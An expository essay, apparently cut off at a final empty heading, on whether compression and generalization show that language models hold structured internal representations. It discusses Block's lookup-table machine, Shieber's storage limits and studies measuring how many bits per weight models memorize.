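# Compression and unbounded generalization as grounds for inferring internal structure in language models

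## The argument from behaviour to internal structure, and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. A model gives sensible replies to an enormous variety of questions, and it does so with a fixed, finite set of numbers. From these two facts, some researchers and philosophers infer that the model cannot be retrieving stored answers and must contain some organized counterpart of the things it writes about, such as places and their distances, numbers and their sums, and people and what they want. If the inference is sound, people can learn something about how a model works from its behaviour alone. Others think the two facts prove much less.

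### What is inside a language model

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on the model's *weights*, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. The last layer yields a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process, building a reply one token at a time. The model's *internal states* are the numbers its layers produce along the way, which differ from input to input.

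Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the model on a stretch of real text and assigns a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero when the model confidently predicted the right token and large when it confidently predicted a wrong one. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text.

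Predicting the next token well can take some knowledge, though the task sounds shallow. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, borrow an example from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to be either party, but human readers have no doubt that it is the councilmen, because they know what councilmen worry about. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two incurs a loss of $\log 2$, or one bit, that a human reader would avoid. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so these losses add up, and further training tends to reduce them.

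The procedure leaves open how the model comes to get its pronouns right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the more general point in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Claims about behaviour describe which outputs a system gives for which inputs, while claims about mechanism describe the internal steps that lead from one to the other. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a driver, Maha. She is going home along a route she has memorized when her partner phones and asks her to collect the children from school, which she has never done from where she is. She gets home with the children. She may have used a map, on paper or in her head, but she might also have tried every road until she found the school, or have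 a habit of turning right that happens to lead there in this town. Coming home without them wouldn't show that she had no map either, since roadworks might have blocked every route. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is *diagnostic* of an inner representation. Behaviour can still be evidence, and Yetman thinks some of it is good enough to make certain mechanisms highly implausible.

People who write about language models easily shift from one kind of claim to the other. In the 2021 paper that popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman notes that this description has two readings. It may mean only that the model produces text that fits the statistics of other text, which is trivially true and describes the task. Or it may mean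 that the model draws its output from a stored table of word sequences, which is a claim about mechanism and could be false.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The model is competent over a vast, perhaps unbounded, range of new inputs.
2. Its weights are finite, and too few to list the answers.
3. So it must compute its answers with shared machinery, which amounts to compression.
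4. Compression good enough to generalize must capture the structure of the domain.
5. So the model has structured representations.

The "domain" is whatever the inputs are about, such as arithmetic or the streets of Toronto. To *generalize* is to perform correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. *Compression* means using regularities in data to describe them in fewer bits than the raw data take. A *lookup table* is a mechanism that stores an answer for each input separately and computes nothing else. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that runs to 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that can carry on any conversation by looking up every reply.

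Arora and Goyal give a counting version of the first three steps. Suppose that understanding a passage requires several basic skills at once, and that there are 20,000 such skills (they speak of "tens of thousands"). These make nearly 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> combinations of four. A model that could handle only a tenth of them would handle over three hundred times as many combinations as there were tokens in Llama 2's training text. It must therefore have become competent at combinations that never appeared in its training. The calculation assumes a definite list of skills, which nobody has, and somebody still has to show that the model can handle a tenth of the combinations. If both conditions are met, we can infer shared machinery from the count without looking inside the model. Arora and Goyal infer only "some internal combinational process", and they leave open what the process is like.

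In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) illustrates the inference from compression to structure with a file that holds a million worked examples of arithmetic. Any compression program could shrink the file, but the greatest compression would probably come from deriving the principles of arithmetic and storing the code for a calculator. The calculator could then reconstruct all million examples and do every other sum as well. Similarly, a program that encoded the law that force equals mass times acceleration could discard many words when compressing an encyclopedia's pages on physics. Step 4 generalizes this idea.

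The argument is also weakest here. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) contrasts two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could have made the same records much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand. Both are compression, but the shorthand is *shallow compression* because it exploits only regularities in how Brahe wrote things down.

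Queloz and Beckmann observe that the shorthand generalizes to other texts in the same notation. This weakens a defender's reply that step 4 requires compression good enough to generalize, and that no shorthand can predict where Venus will be next week. So the strength of step 4 depends on which new cases the model handles, and a language model's new cases are themselves text.

### Four conclusions and some adding machines

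Structured representation is the most ambitious of four conclusions that the evidence might support. Addition illustrates the differences between them. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 separately. The simplest machine for the job is a pure lookup table, which stores all 10,000 sums and never makes a mistake.

The most modest conclusion is *no table*, meaning that the system does not store its outputs case by case. This does not establish *shared computation*, in which the same internal parts serve many different inputs. Suppose a machine has 10,000 separate counters, one for each pair of numbers it can add. The counter for 47 + 38 starts at 47, counts up 38 times and prints the result. The machine stores no sums, but it lacks shared computation because each counter handles only its own pair. The counters would take up more space than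 a table of the sums, so limited space counts against both designs.

A system has *domain information* when someone could recover facts about the subject matter from its behaviour or internal states. A machine that prints 7 for every question uses the same parts for all 10,000 pairs, but nobody could learn any arithmetic from it. That machine also cannot add. Any machine that adds correctly, even the plain table, has domain information in its answers alone. For a competent system, the conclusion is therefore interesting only when the information goes beyond the answers, as when an observer can tell from the machine's internal states whether the units column produced a carry.

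*Structured representation* requires two further things: internal states that correspond to the parts and relations of the domain, and an output that depends causally on those states. Suppose an adding machine has no units column and no carry. It uses only the tens digits, sorts the pairs of numbers into 100 groups of 100, and answers with the average sum for the group. It gives 79 for every sum of a number in the forties and a number in the thirties, including 47 + 38, which should be 85. Its parts are shared, and its answers hold some information about addition, since they rise when either tens digit does. Now suppose the machine also has a lamp that lights whenever the two units digits add up to ten or more, but affects nothing else in the machine. An observer could read the carry off the lamp, but removing the lamp would change none of the answers.

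A machine that uses the method children learn at school adds the units, holds the carry, and then adds the tens. It too has a state that stands for the carry, but if someone flips that state, 47 + 38 comes out as 75, which is ten too low.

The averaging machine and the school method each store 100 numbers (100 averages in one, the 100 sums of single digits in the other), so storage hardly distinguishes them, but accuracy does. Even together, small size and perfect accuracy do not show that a machine uses the school method. A machine that converted both numbers to binary, added them and converted the result back would be about as small and just as accurate, but would contain no decimal carry.

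### Who argues this way and who resists

The opposing view, which Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary picture, is that a language model is an enormous n-gram model, which tallies how often each word follows the few words before it. Such a model would be close to Block's machine. Beckmann and Queloz grant that this is the most parsimonious explanation but reject it, mainly because of what researchers have found inside trained models and not because of limited storage. Millière and Buckner treat the same picture as a null hypothesis, to be held until evidence refutes it. They take it seriously because neural networks can memorize random labels for millions of examples, where there is no principle to learn, but they also end up rejecting it.

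Yetman comes closest to making the whole argument. Yetman argues that a lookup table should fail on unfamiliar inputs, that some models succeed on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar, and that representation is the only serious explanation left. This argument by elimination depends on considering all the serious alternatives, and it passes rather quickly over the possibility that a model shares computation across inputs without representing much. Yetman does consider one such alternative, a "fuzzy" table that sorts similar inputs into buckets and gives each bucket similar outputs, but replies that the buckets are themselves representations of features of the input.

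That reply works because Yetman requires less than structured representation. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The states need not match the domain part by part, so the averaging machine plausibly represents tens digits. Yetman also takes no position on whether a language model represents the world or only features of text.

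Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and argue that models have robust representations of the world. Part of their case is that, in models trained only on text, the vectors for colour words partly match people's judgements of how similar colours are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also holds that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it.

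*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, does not state the argument, even in its section on understanding by Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues. The closest it comes is a remark in its chapter on modelling that a model which relies on retrieving stored text has less need to learn compact, abstract representations than one that must pass everything through a bottleneck. This suggests that limited memory encourages such representations, which is much weaker than claiming that it forces a model to learn them.

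Among those who resist the argument, Bender and Alexander Koller are the most instructive, because in 2020 they reached the opposite conclusion from much the same premises. In a passage that Yetman quotes, they wrote that to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs, a model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". No model can do that, so they expected the competence to fail. They were disputing step 1, so anyone who now accepts step 1 can use the same reasoning to support step 3.

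Chiang objects to a later step in the argument. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got nearly all two-digit sums right but only ten per cent of five-digit ones. Hardly any web pages contain "245 + 821", so Chiang did not think the model was simply memorizing. But its mistakes suggested that it was not carrying the 1, and Chiang concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. In effect, Chiang accepts "no table" but denies structured representation. GPT-3's arithmetic is no guide to current models, but one could still take the same position on other domains.

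*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, "do not model the world; they model text", and that they continue patterns where a reasoner would infer. This has some force as an objection to step 4, for the reason illustrated by the stenographer. Yetman's question about the parrots applies if the claim is about mechanism, because continuing patterns in text is the task, and a system might do it by inference or by some other means.

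### Understanding is a further question

Even if step 5 were established beyond doubt, whether the model *understands* anything would depend on what understanding is. Potts, Icard and colleagues distinguish three families of views. Internalists hold that understanding language means retrieving the right internal structures in response to it, so structured representation would meet most of what they require. Referentialists require that the system be in a position to know what it would take for a sentence to be true, which requires a connection to things outside the text. Pragmatists require only the right dispositions to use language. If they are right, reliable behaviour is enough for understanding, and the five steps are irrelevant.

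Other writers draw these distinctions differently. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, treats reliable behaviour as necessary for understanding and internal representations as sufficient. Queloz and Beckmann call competence a behavioural property and understanding a cognitive one. They hold that a system understands a domain when it has a model of the domain's relations that helps it predict and compress. On their view, the five steps, if sound, would come very close to establishing understanding.

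Potts and colleagues argue that, for an internalist or a referentialist, behavioural tests will always have gaps that could let an unsophisticated model pass, and a model with the right structures might still not show them in its behaviour. With GPT-3, one prompt could get a surprisingly coherent answer and another utter nonsense, which left it unclear what either result implied about the model's internal structure. Potts and colleagues therefore call for researchers to examine internal states directly and, where possible, to change them and observe the effect on the output.

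## Why a stored list of answers is ruled out

Step 2 of the argument is that a model has too few weights to store a list of its answers. Philosophers were debating such lists decades before language models existed. Most of the debate concerns a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, and the debate mixes the question of whether such a list could conceivably produce intelligent conversation with the question of whether anything that actually exists could be producing it that way.

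### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the view, being intelligent is simply being able to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, regardless of how the replies are produced.

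Block's counterexample has that capacity and is plainly stupid. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can produce only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations that could take place is finite too. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every one in which the second party's remarks make sense. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record the results on tape, and the machine then works as follows:

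1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the recordings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

A second version searches a tree instead of a list of strings. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply is a branch for everything the interrogator might say next, and each branch holds one prepared reply. This saves space, because conversations that start the same way share the same stored opening, but it makes the machine no more intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of everything it says, including any good puns.

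Block's argument does not depend on the programmers. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident, because it would still process information in only the most elementary way. He concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly is not logically sufficient for intelligence, and that how a system produces its responses also matters.

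In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. On his account, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Block stipulates that the machine's replies are sensible throughout the hour, so its behaviour presumably differs from an intelligent speaker's in some other way. If it does, examining a wider range of its behaviour would expose the list, which helps anyone hoping to infer mechanism from behaviour.

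### Counting the conversations

Block raises the obvious objection himself. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's test might take 100 such sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. In fact six sentences are enough to pass that mark, since they make 10<sup>90</sup> strings and the usual estimate for particles is around 10<sup>80</sup>. The tree does better, because it holds only one reply to each remark and so only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply. That still leaves 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

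Block's main reply is that none of this matters, because the view under attack is a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim whether or not anyone could build it. Block also doubts that physics forbids the machine. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. A more limited version might also be good enough, perhaps one that uses only the 850 words of Basic English, or one that only has to do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person.

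### How long a stored conversation could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts the logical point. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he calculates that a memorizing machine in our universe could pass only a test lasting less than a minute. He redoes the calculation more carefully in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014).

People speak at about 200 words a minute. Shieber credits each word with five bits of information, which makes the next word about as hard to guess as a choice among 32 equally likely ones. This is much less than the size of anyone's vocabulary, because most words would make no sense at a given point. Speech then carries about 16.7 bits a second, and in $t$ seconds an interrogator could say any of roughly $2^{16.7t}$ things. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each of them, a store of $C$ bits lasts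 for

$$t = \frac{\log_2 C}{16.7} \text{ seconds.}$$

Shieber sets $C$ at about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. This is one bit for each Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres, in a sphere whose diameter in light years equals the age of the universe in years. A machine with that much storage runs out of answers after 36.6 seconds.

The time is so short because every extra second of conversation multiplies the storage required by about 100,000. If the universe were ten times older, it would have a thousand times the volume, and the machine would last 0.6 seconds longer. Leaving gaps in the list doesn't help much either. A machine that covered only one conversation in a million would gain twenty bits of conversation, or 1.2 seconds.

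A store the size of the universe would also be too slow, because light takes billions of years to cross it. A signal from memory must arrive before the conversation ends, so a machine that can converse for 37 seconds can use only the memory within 37 light-seconds. A store of that radius holds enough answers for only 27.2 seconds of conversation, which reduces the usable radius again. When the calculation is repeated, the limit settles at 27.1 seconds, regardless of the size of the universe.

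| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but only as far as signals can travel in time | 27.1 seconds |
| The Earth, same density | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, same density | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The last row uses a storage density that an engineer might hope to achieve, and it allows about nineteen words. Shieber concludes that limits this short are incompatible with the notion of a Turing test.

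The result hardly depends on the physics. If the 2007 paper's estimate of the universe's capacity were wrong by a thousand orders of magnitude, the list would still run out in under five minutes. Shieber also answers Block's appeal to infinitely divisible matter. According to work in quantum gravity, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely its contents divide. Using that limit instead of the Planck volumes lowers the figure from 27 seconds to 18.

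Other estimates of the number of possible conversations differ enormously, but all are far too large for a stored list. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of 100-word conversations at 10<sup>400</sup> by allowing any of 10,000 words in every position, while Shieber's five bits a word would give about 10<sup>150</sup>. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) limits the interrogator to 500 characters a turn, nearly all of them in common words, and still finds over 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks. For an interview of fifty turns, McDermott gives a total of about 10<sup>17,500</sup>. (Multiplying it out gives 10<sup>18,350</sup>, but the discrepancy, a factor of 10<sup>850</sup>, doesn't affect the conclusion.) McDermott's table would also have to store the timing of each reply, since a person should take longer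 to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

A language model is much smaller than any of these stores. At sixteen bits for each of its 70 billion weights, Llama 2 has about 10<sup>12</sup> bits, enough by Shieber's formula for a list that covers no more than eight words. This assumes that a model can use all of its space. The experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) set out to measure how much it can actually use.

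All these figures are for a machine that can handle any conversation of a given length. A real test consists of only a few conversations, and a machine that had stored just those would need very little space. Shieber answers this objection with statistics. Suppose an interrogator draws $k$ conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the system does well in more than three quarters of them. If $k is large, the system can very probably handle more than half of all possible conversations. If it could handle fewer than half, the chance of such a result would be less than $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand.

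The guarantee holds only if the interrogator's choices are random and the machine's builders did not know them in advance. Shieber gives the example of a rigged demonstration, in which the questioner keeps to topics the program can handle. An outsider would find the transcript just as impressive.

### What behaviour entails and what it shows

Block's and Shieber's claims are compatible. A stored list could in principle produce sensible conversation, as Block says, but Shieber is right that in the actual world a few minutes of such conversation show that there is more than a list. Similarly, a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, but anyone who saw this would conclude that the coin was biased. The argument from behaviour to structure is about models that run on real computers, so it depends only on Shieber's point.

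*Understanding AI* (2024) accepts McDermott's point that a machine that produces human-like answers by looking them up is at best a logical possibility. It still maintains that behavioural methods can never fully overcome the worry that a system works this way. That is true if fully overcoming the worry requires logical certainty, but we don't require logical certainty about the mechanism of anything else.

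Block considers repairing the behaviourist definition by adding that a system must give its sensible replies without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He answers that this gives up behaviourism, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. A behaviourist might object to such a condition, but someone who wants to draw conclusions about what happens inside has no reason to.

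McDermott also disputes Block's argument, but on the grounds that even the table might be intelligent. Suppose a program contains an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind and runs in a loop: it reads a remark, updates its beliefs, replies, and reads the next remark. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, often speed up loops by "unrolling" them, which means writing out several copies of the instructions in a row so that the loop repeats fewer times. If a compiler did this for the whole hour of conversation and for every possible remark, the program would become Block's table. Its replies would stay the same throughout the process, and McDermott finds no point at which its intelligence would disappear.

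This may not persuade someone who thinks a property can fade without disappearing at any particular point, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. But suppose McDermott is right that the fully unrolled program is intelligent. That program has no state that stands for the weather or for Pradeep, the friend Aunt Bertha is talking to. It has only a record of the remarks so far and a stored entry that matches them. Intelligence would then be possible without structured representation, and we would still have to find out whether a given system has structured representations or only a stored list.

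McDermott also points out that *any* machine that runs for an hour can be in only finitely many situations, so somebody could in principle draw its behaviour as one of Block's trees. Keeping track of a position in a tree of 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes takes only a few kilobytes, but storing a separate instruction for every node is impossible. A machine with a compact rule for getting from each node to the next would follow exactly the same tree, and the size of the tree doesn't limit how simple or sophisticated that rule might be. Block describes an extreme case, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and so types whatever the person would have typed. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation takes more time but doesn't require a longer list.

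### Levesque's summation room

Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), tries to draw a more positive conclusion from the impossibility of the table. He is responding to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Searle claims that the man could memorize the book and still not understand any Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book, and illustrates this with arithmetic, where we know what the possible books look like.

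In Levesque's *summation room*, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. Book A is a pure lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, and each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number. This continues for twenty levels, and the last level gives the sum. A person who used Book A would not be adding, but the book cannot exist because it would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. A book with only 10<sup>20</sup> of the answers could perhaps exist, but the chance that it had the answer for a random list would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>.

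Book B is no bigger than a pamphlet. It has a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits, and procedures for adding one digit to a running total, working down a column of digits, and moving across the columns from right to left with the carry. Levesque holds that anyone who learned Book B would literally be adding, even if they had never heard of addition.

Book C, the mixed case, comes with a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. There are 10<sup>20</sup> such pairs, which Levesque thought was about the most anyone could build a device to store in 2009. The reader keeps a running total and looks up its sum with each new number, following further instructions for the digits that overflow. Levesque argues that this too is addition, because it treats each ten-digit number as a single digit and so uses Book B's method in base ten billion.

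Levesque concludes from these cases that if the answers won't fit in memory, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He counts any procedure that does this for every list as addition, however bizarre it looks. This is convincing for arithmetic, partly because "addition" covers so many procedures. Someone using Book B carries from the units to the tens, while someone using Book C never does, because the device returns all the digits of a pair's sum at once. So, as with the adding machine that worked in binary, ruling out Book A doesn't show whether the person in the room carries from the units to the tens.

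Levesque then returns to Chinese and argues that since trickery cannot produce the sums, it would be ludicrous to think that it could produce an unrestricted conversation, which is far more complex. But sums and conversation also differ in how many answers are acceptable. A sum has one right answer, so any shortcut that ignores part of the input will soon get one wrong. In conversation, many replies to a remark are acceptable, including some that ignore most of what the other person said.

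### A few trees and a bag of tricks

Block had already thought of exploiting this. People in long conversations misread things, lose interest, complain, and reply to a stray word instead of the point. Block suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might therefore be a hybrid, with "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks". The tricks would be like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist.

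ELIZA looked for keywords and ranked them. "Father" outranked "everybody", so to "My father is afraid of everybody" it might answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so it could return people's sentences as questions. It also saved sentences that contained "my". If someone had typed "my boyfriend made me come here" and later typed something without a keyword, ELIZA could ask whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend. If nothing else applied, it used an all-purpose reply.

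The version that Block describes was two hundred lines of code and had some reply to any sentence, including all 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. Counting the strings cannot rule out a program like this, because the program is small. Its replies stopped making sense once people began to test it, and that exposed it.

McDermott argues that Block can't rely on the hybrid, because nobody has a short list of tricks that would make the table much smaller while leaving it both trivial and able to pass the test. Suppose the interrogator introduces himself as Pradeep and says he will check later whether the machine remembers his name. A pure tree needs separate sets of branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, identical except for the name. A programmer could instead store the name in one place and use a single set of branches for everyone. The machine would then be keeping a piece of information and using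 it later, as ordinary programs do, rather than just looking up answers in a slightly smaller table. In McDermott's view, a programmer who kept making such changes would be doing research in artificial intelligence.

McDermott's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a slightly improved ELIZA would be enough, but it is less helpful with language models. He was writing in 2013, when no program could hold an open conversation for an hour, and was thinking of tricks that a programmer would have to invent one by one. Training can put a very large number of tricks into a network without anyone listing them, and can store examples alongside them. Yetman cites a 2023 finding by Tom Henighan and colleagues that networks can hold individual data points, as well as general features, in *superposition*, meaning that many items overlap in the same set of internal numbers. A model might recall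 some answers, use rough rules for others and work out the rest properly.

That possibility explains why Millière and Buckner say that getting beyond the comparison with Block's machine still depends on careful study of how models learn and what happens inside them. This requirement is reasonable for the hybrid but unnecessary for the pure table, which arithmetic is enough to rule out.

Counting rules out a stored table of answers and also shows that some computation is shared, because a system that handles more inputs than it has parts cannot reserve a part for each. The sharing may be very shallow, though. ELIZA's rule for "father" applies to every sentence that contains the word, and it can give the same reply to someone whose father has just died and to someone whose father has just won the lottery. Ruling out a large collection of such rules would require finding inputs on which the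 rules fail and the model succeeds.

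## How much a language model can store, compared with its training data

No model has room for a reply to every possible conversation, but its training text would take up much less space. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A model that stored all of that text could answer many questions by finding the most similar passage and copying what came next. Whether a model could work this way depends on how much information its weights can hold, which several research groups have tried to measure.

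### Filling a model with random text

John Morris and colleagues argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can produce a sentence without having stored it, so reciting a text doesn't prove that the model memorized it. For example, a model that can multiply will give the right answer for 2<sup>100</sup> whether or not its training data contained it.

They therefore define memorization through compression. A technique called arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a compressed file, in which a passage $x$ with probability $p(x)$ takes up about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a *reference model*, which stands in for the general pattern of the data. The trained model has memorized as many bits of a passage as it saves beyond the reference:

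$$\text{memorized bits} = \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 220 bits, it has memorized zero. Anything else it has learned that helps with the passage counts as generalization.

With ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model, and no model captures the general pattern of English perfectly. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues used text with no pattern, made of 64-token sequences with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. One sequence doesn't help predict another, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode a sequence must come from memorization.

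They trained small models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger collections of these sequences. The amount a model memorized rose with the size of the collection until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights, for example, could hold about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Each weight took up 16 bits of memory. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits did not increase how much a model could memorize.

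The paper covers hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but the largest were used to test whether an observer can tell if a given passage was in the training data, not to measure capacity. Applying the 3.6-bit figure to a model with 8 billion weights therefore means extrapolating by a factor of 400 from the models used to measure it. The figure is also a lower bound on what the weights could hold, since a better training method might fit in more.

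Once a model had stored as much random text as it could, it failed on the rest, because random text can't be compressed to make room. Limited capacity alone therefore doesn't produce internal structure.

Morris and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with web pages. Models memorized individual passages while the collection was small. Once the collection exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less and began to predict unseen text better. They suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them. This is the inference from step 2 to step 3 of the argument, and the timing of the change supports it, provided that the passages have information in common.

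### Capacity for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store, regardless of wording. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Specifying a birth date takes about 16 bits, since there are 67,200 possibilities. A whole biography takes about 48 bits, not counting the name.

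They turned these facts into English sentences, trained models on them, and used each model's errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

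Mixing in junk text reduced storage more. With seven junk tokens for every useful one and 100 repetitions per fact, a model stored only a twentieth as much of the useful material as it did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two. So what a model stores depends on how often something appears and what surrounds it, as well as on the number of weights.

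Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of facts. At 2 bits per weight, those facts would fit into 7 billion weights. A model too small to store the wording of an encyclopedia might therefore still store a table of everything the encyclopedia reports, and could use that table to answer many of the questions people ask chatbots.

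Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small models learning random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. The paper studies grokking, in which a model begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) think limited training and tuning made earlier estimates too low. They trained single-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of values a model needed to represent each token grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

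Basareh and colleagues count the weights that represent the vocabulary separately, and in their experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. Much of the information could be in those weights, so the result does not show that additional facts take almost no storage. In any case, no training method can store more than 16 bits of information in a 16-bit weight.

Their other experiments bear more directly on step 3. Some of their data contained regularities, such as relations that always hold in both directions (if Ana is Ben's cousin, then Ben is Ana's cousin). Models stored more of these facts in the same space than they could store unrelated facts. This is a small, controlled example of models learning a regularity during training and using it to save space.

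### The arithmetic for Llama 3

Morris and colleagues use the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to illustrate the mismatch in size between models and their data. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They put its 15 trillion tokens of training text at "around 7TB on disk", which looks too low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in English. At one byte per character, the whole text would take about 59 terabytes. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public dataset with the same number of tokens, takes up 44 terabytes. Seven terabytes would leave fewer than four bits per token, but specifying one of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary takes 17 bits.

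Seven terabytes is about right for the *compressed* text, however, and that is the fairer comparison. Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random data, which nobody can compress, whereas English is full of regularities. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that the common compression program gzip needs 2.58 bits for each byte of Wikipedia, and that compressors built on language models need only 0.85. If all of the training text compressed as well as Wikipedia does, the sizes would be as follows:

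| | Size |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens as raw text | 59 terabytes |
| The same text at gzip's rate | 19 terabytes |
| The same text at 0.85 bits per byte | 6.3 terabytes |
| 8 billion weights, if all 16 bits of each stored text | 16 gigabytes |
| 8 billion weights at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 gigabytes |
| 8 billion weights at 2 bits each | 2 gigabytes |

At 3.6 bits per weight, the model has room for about one part in 1,700 of its compressed training text. Even if every bit of every weight stored text, it would have room for only one part in 400. So the model cannot store most of the text, whichever estimate of capacity is right.

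Whether a language model can store all its training data depends on how many weights and how much text its developers choose to use. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, that version can store about 180 gigabytes, or one part in 36 of its training data. A developer who kept adding weights without adding text would eventually have a model large enough to store all the text.

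### What still fits

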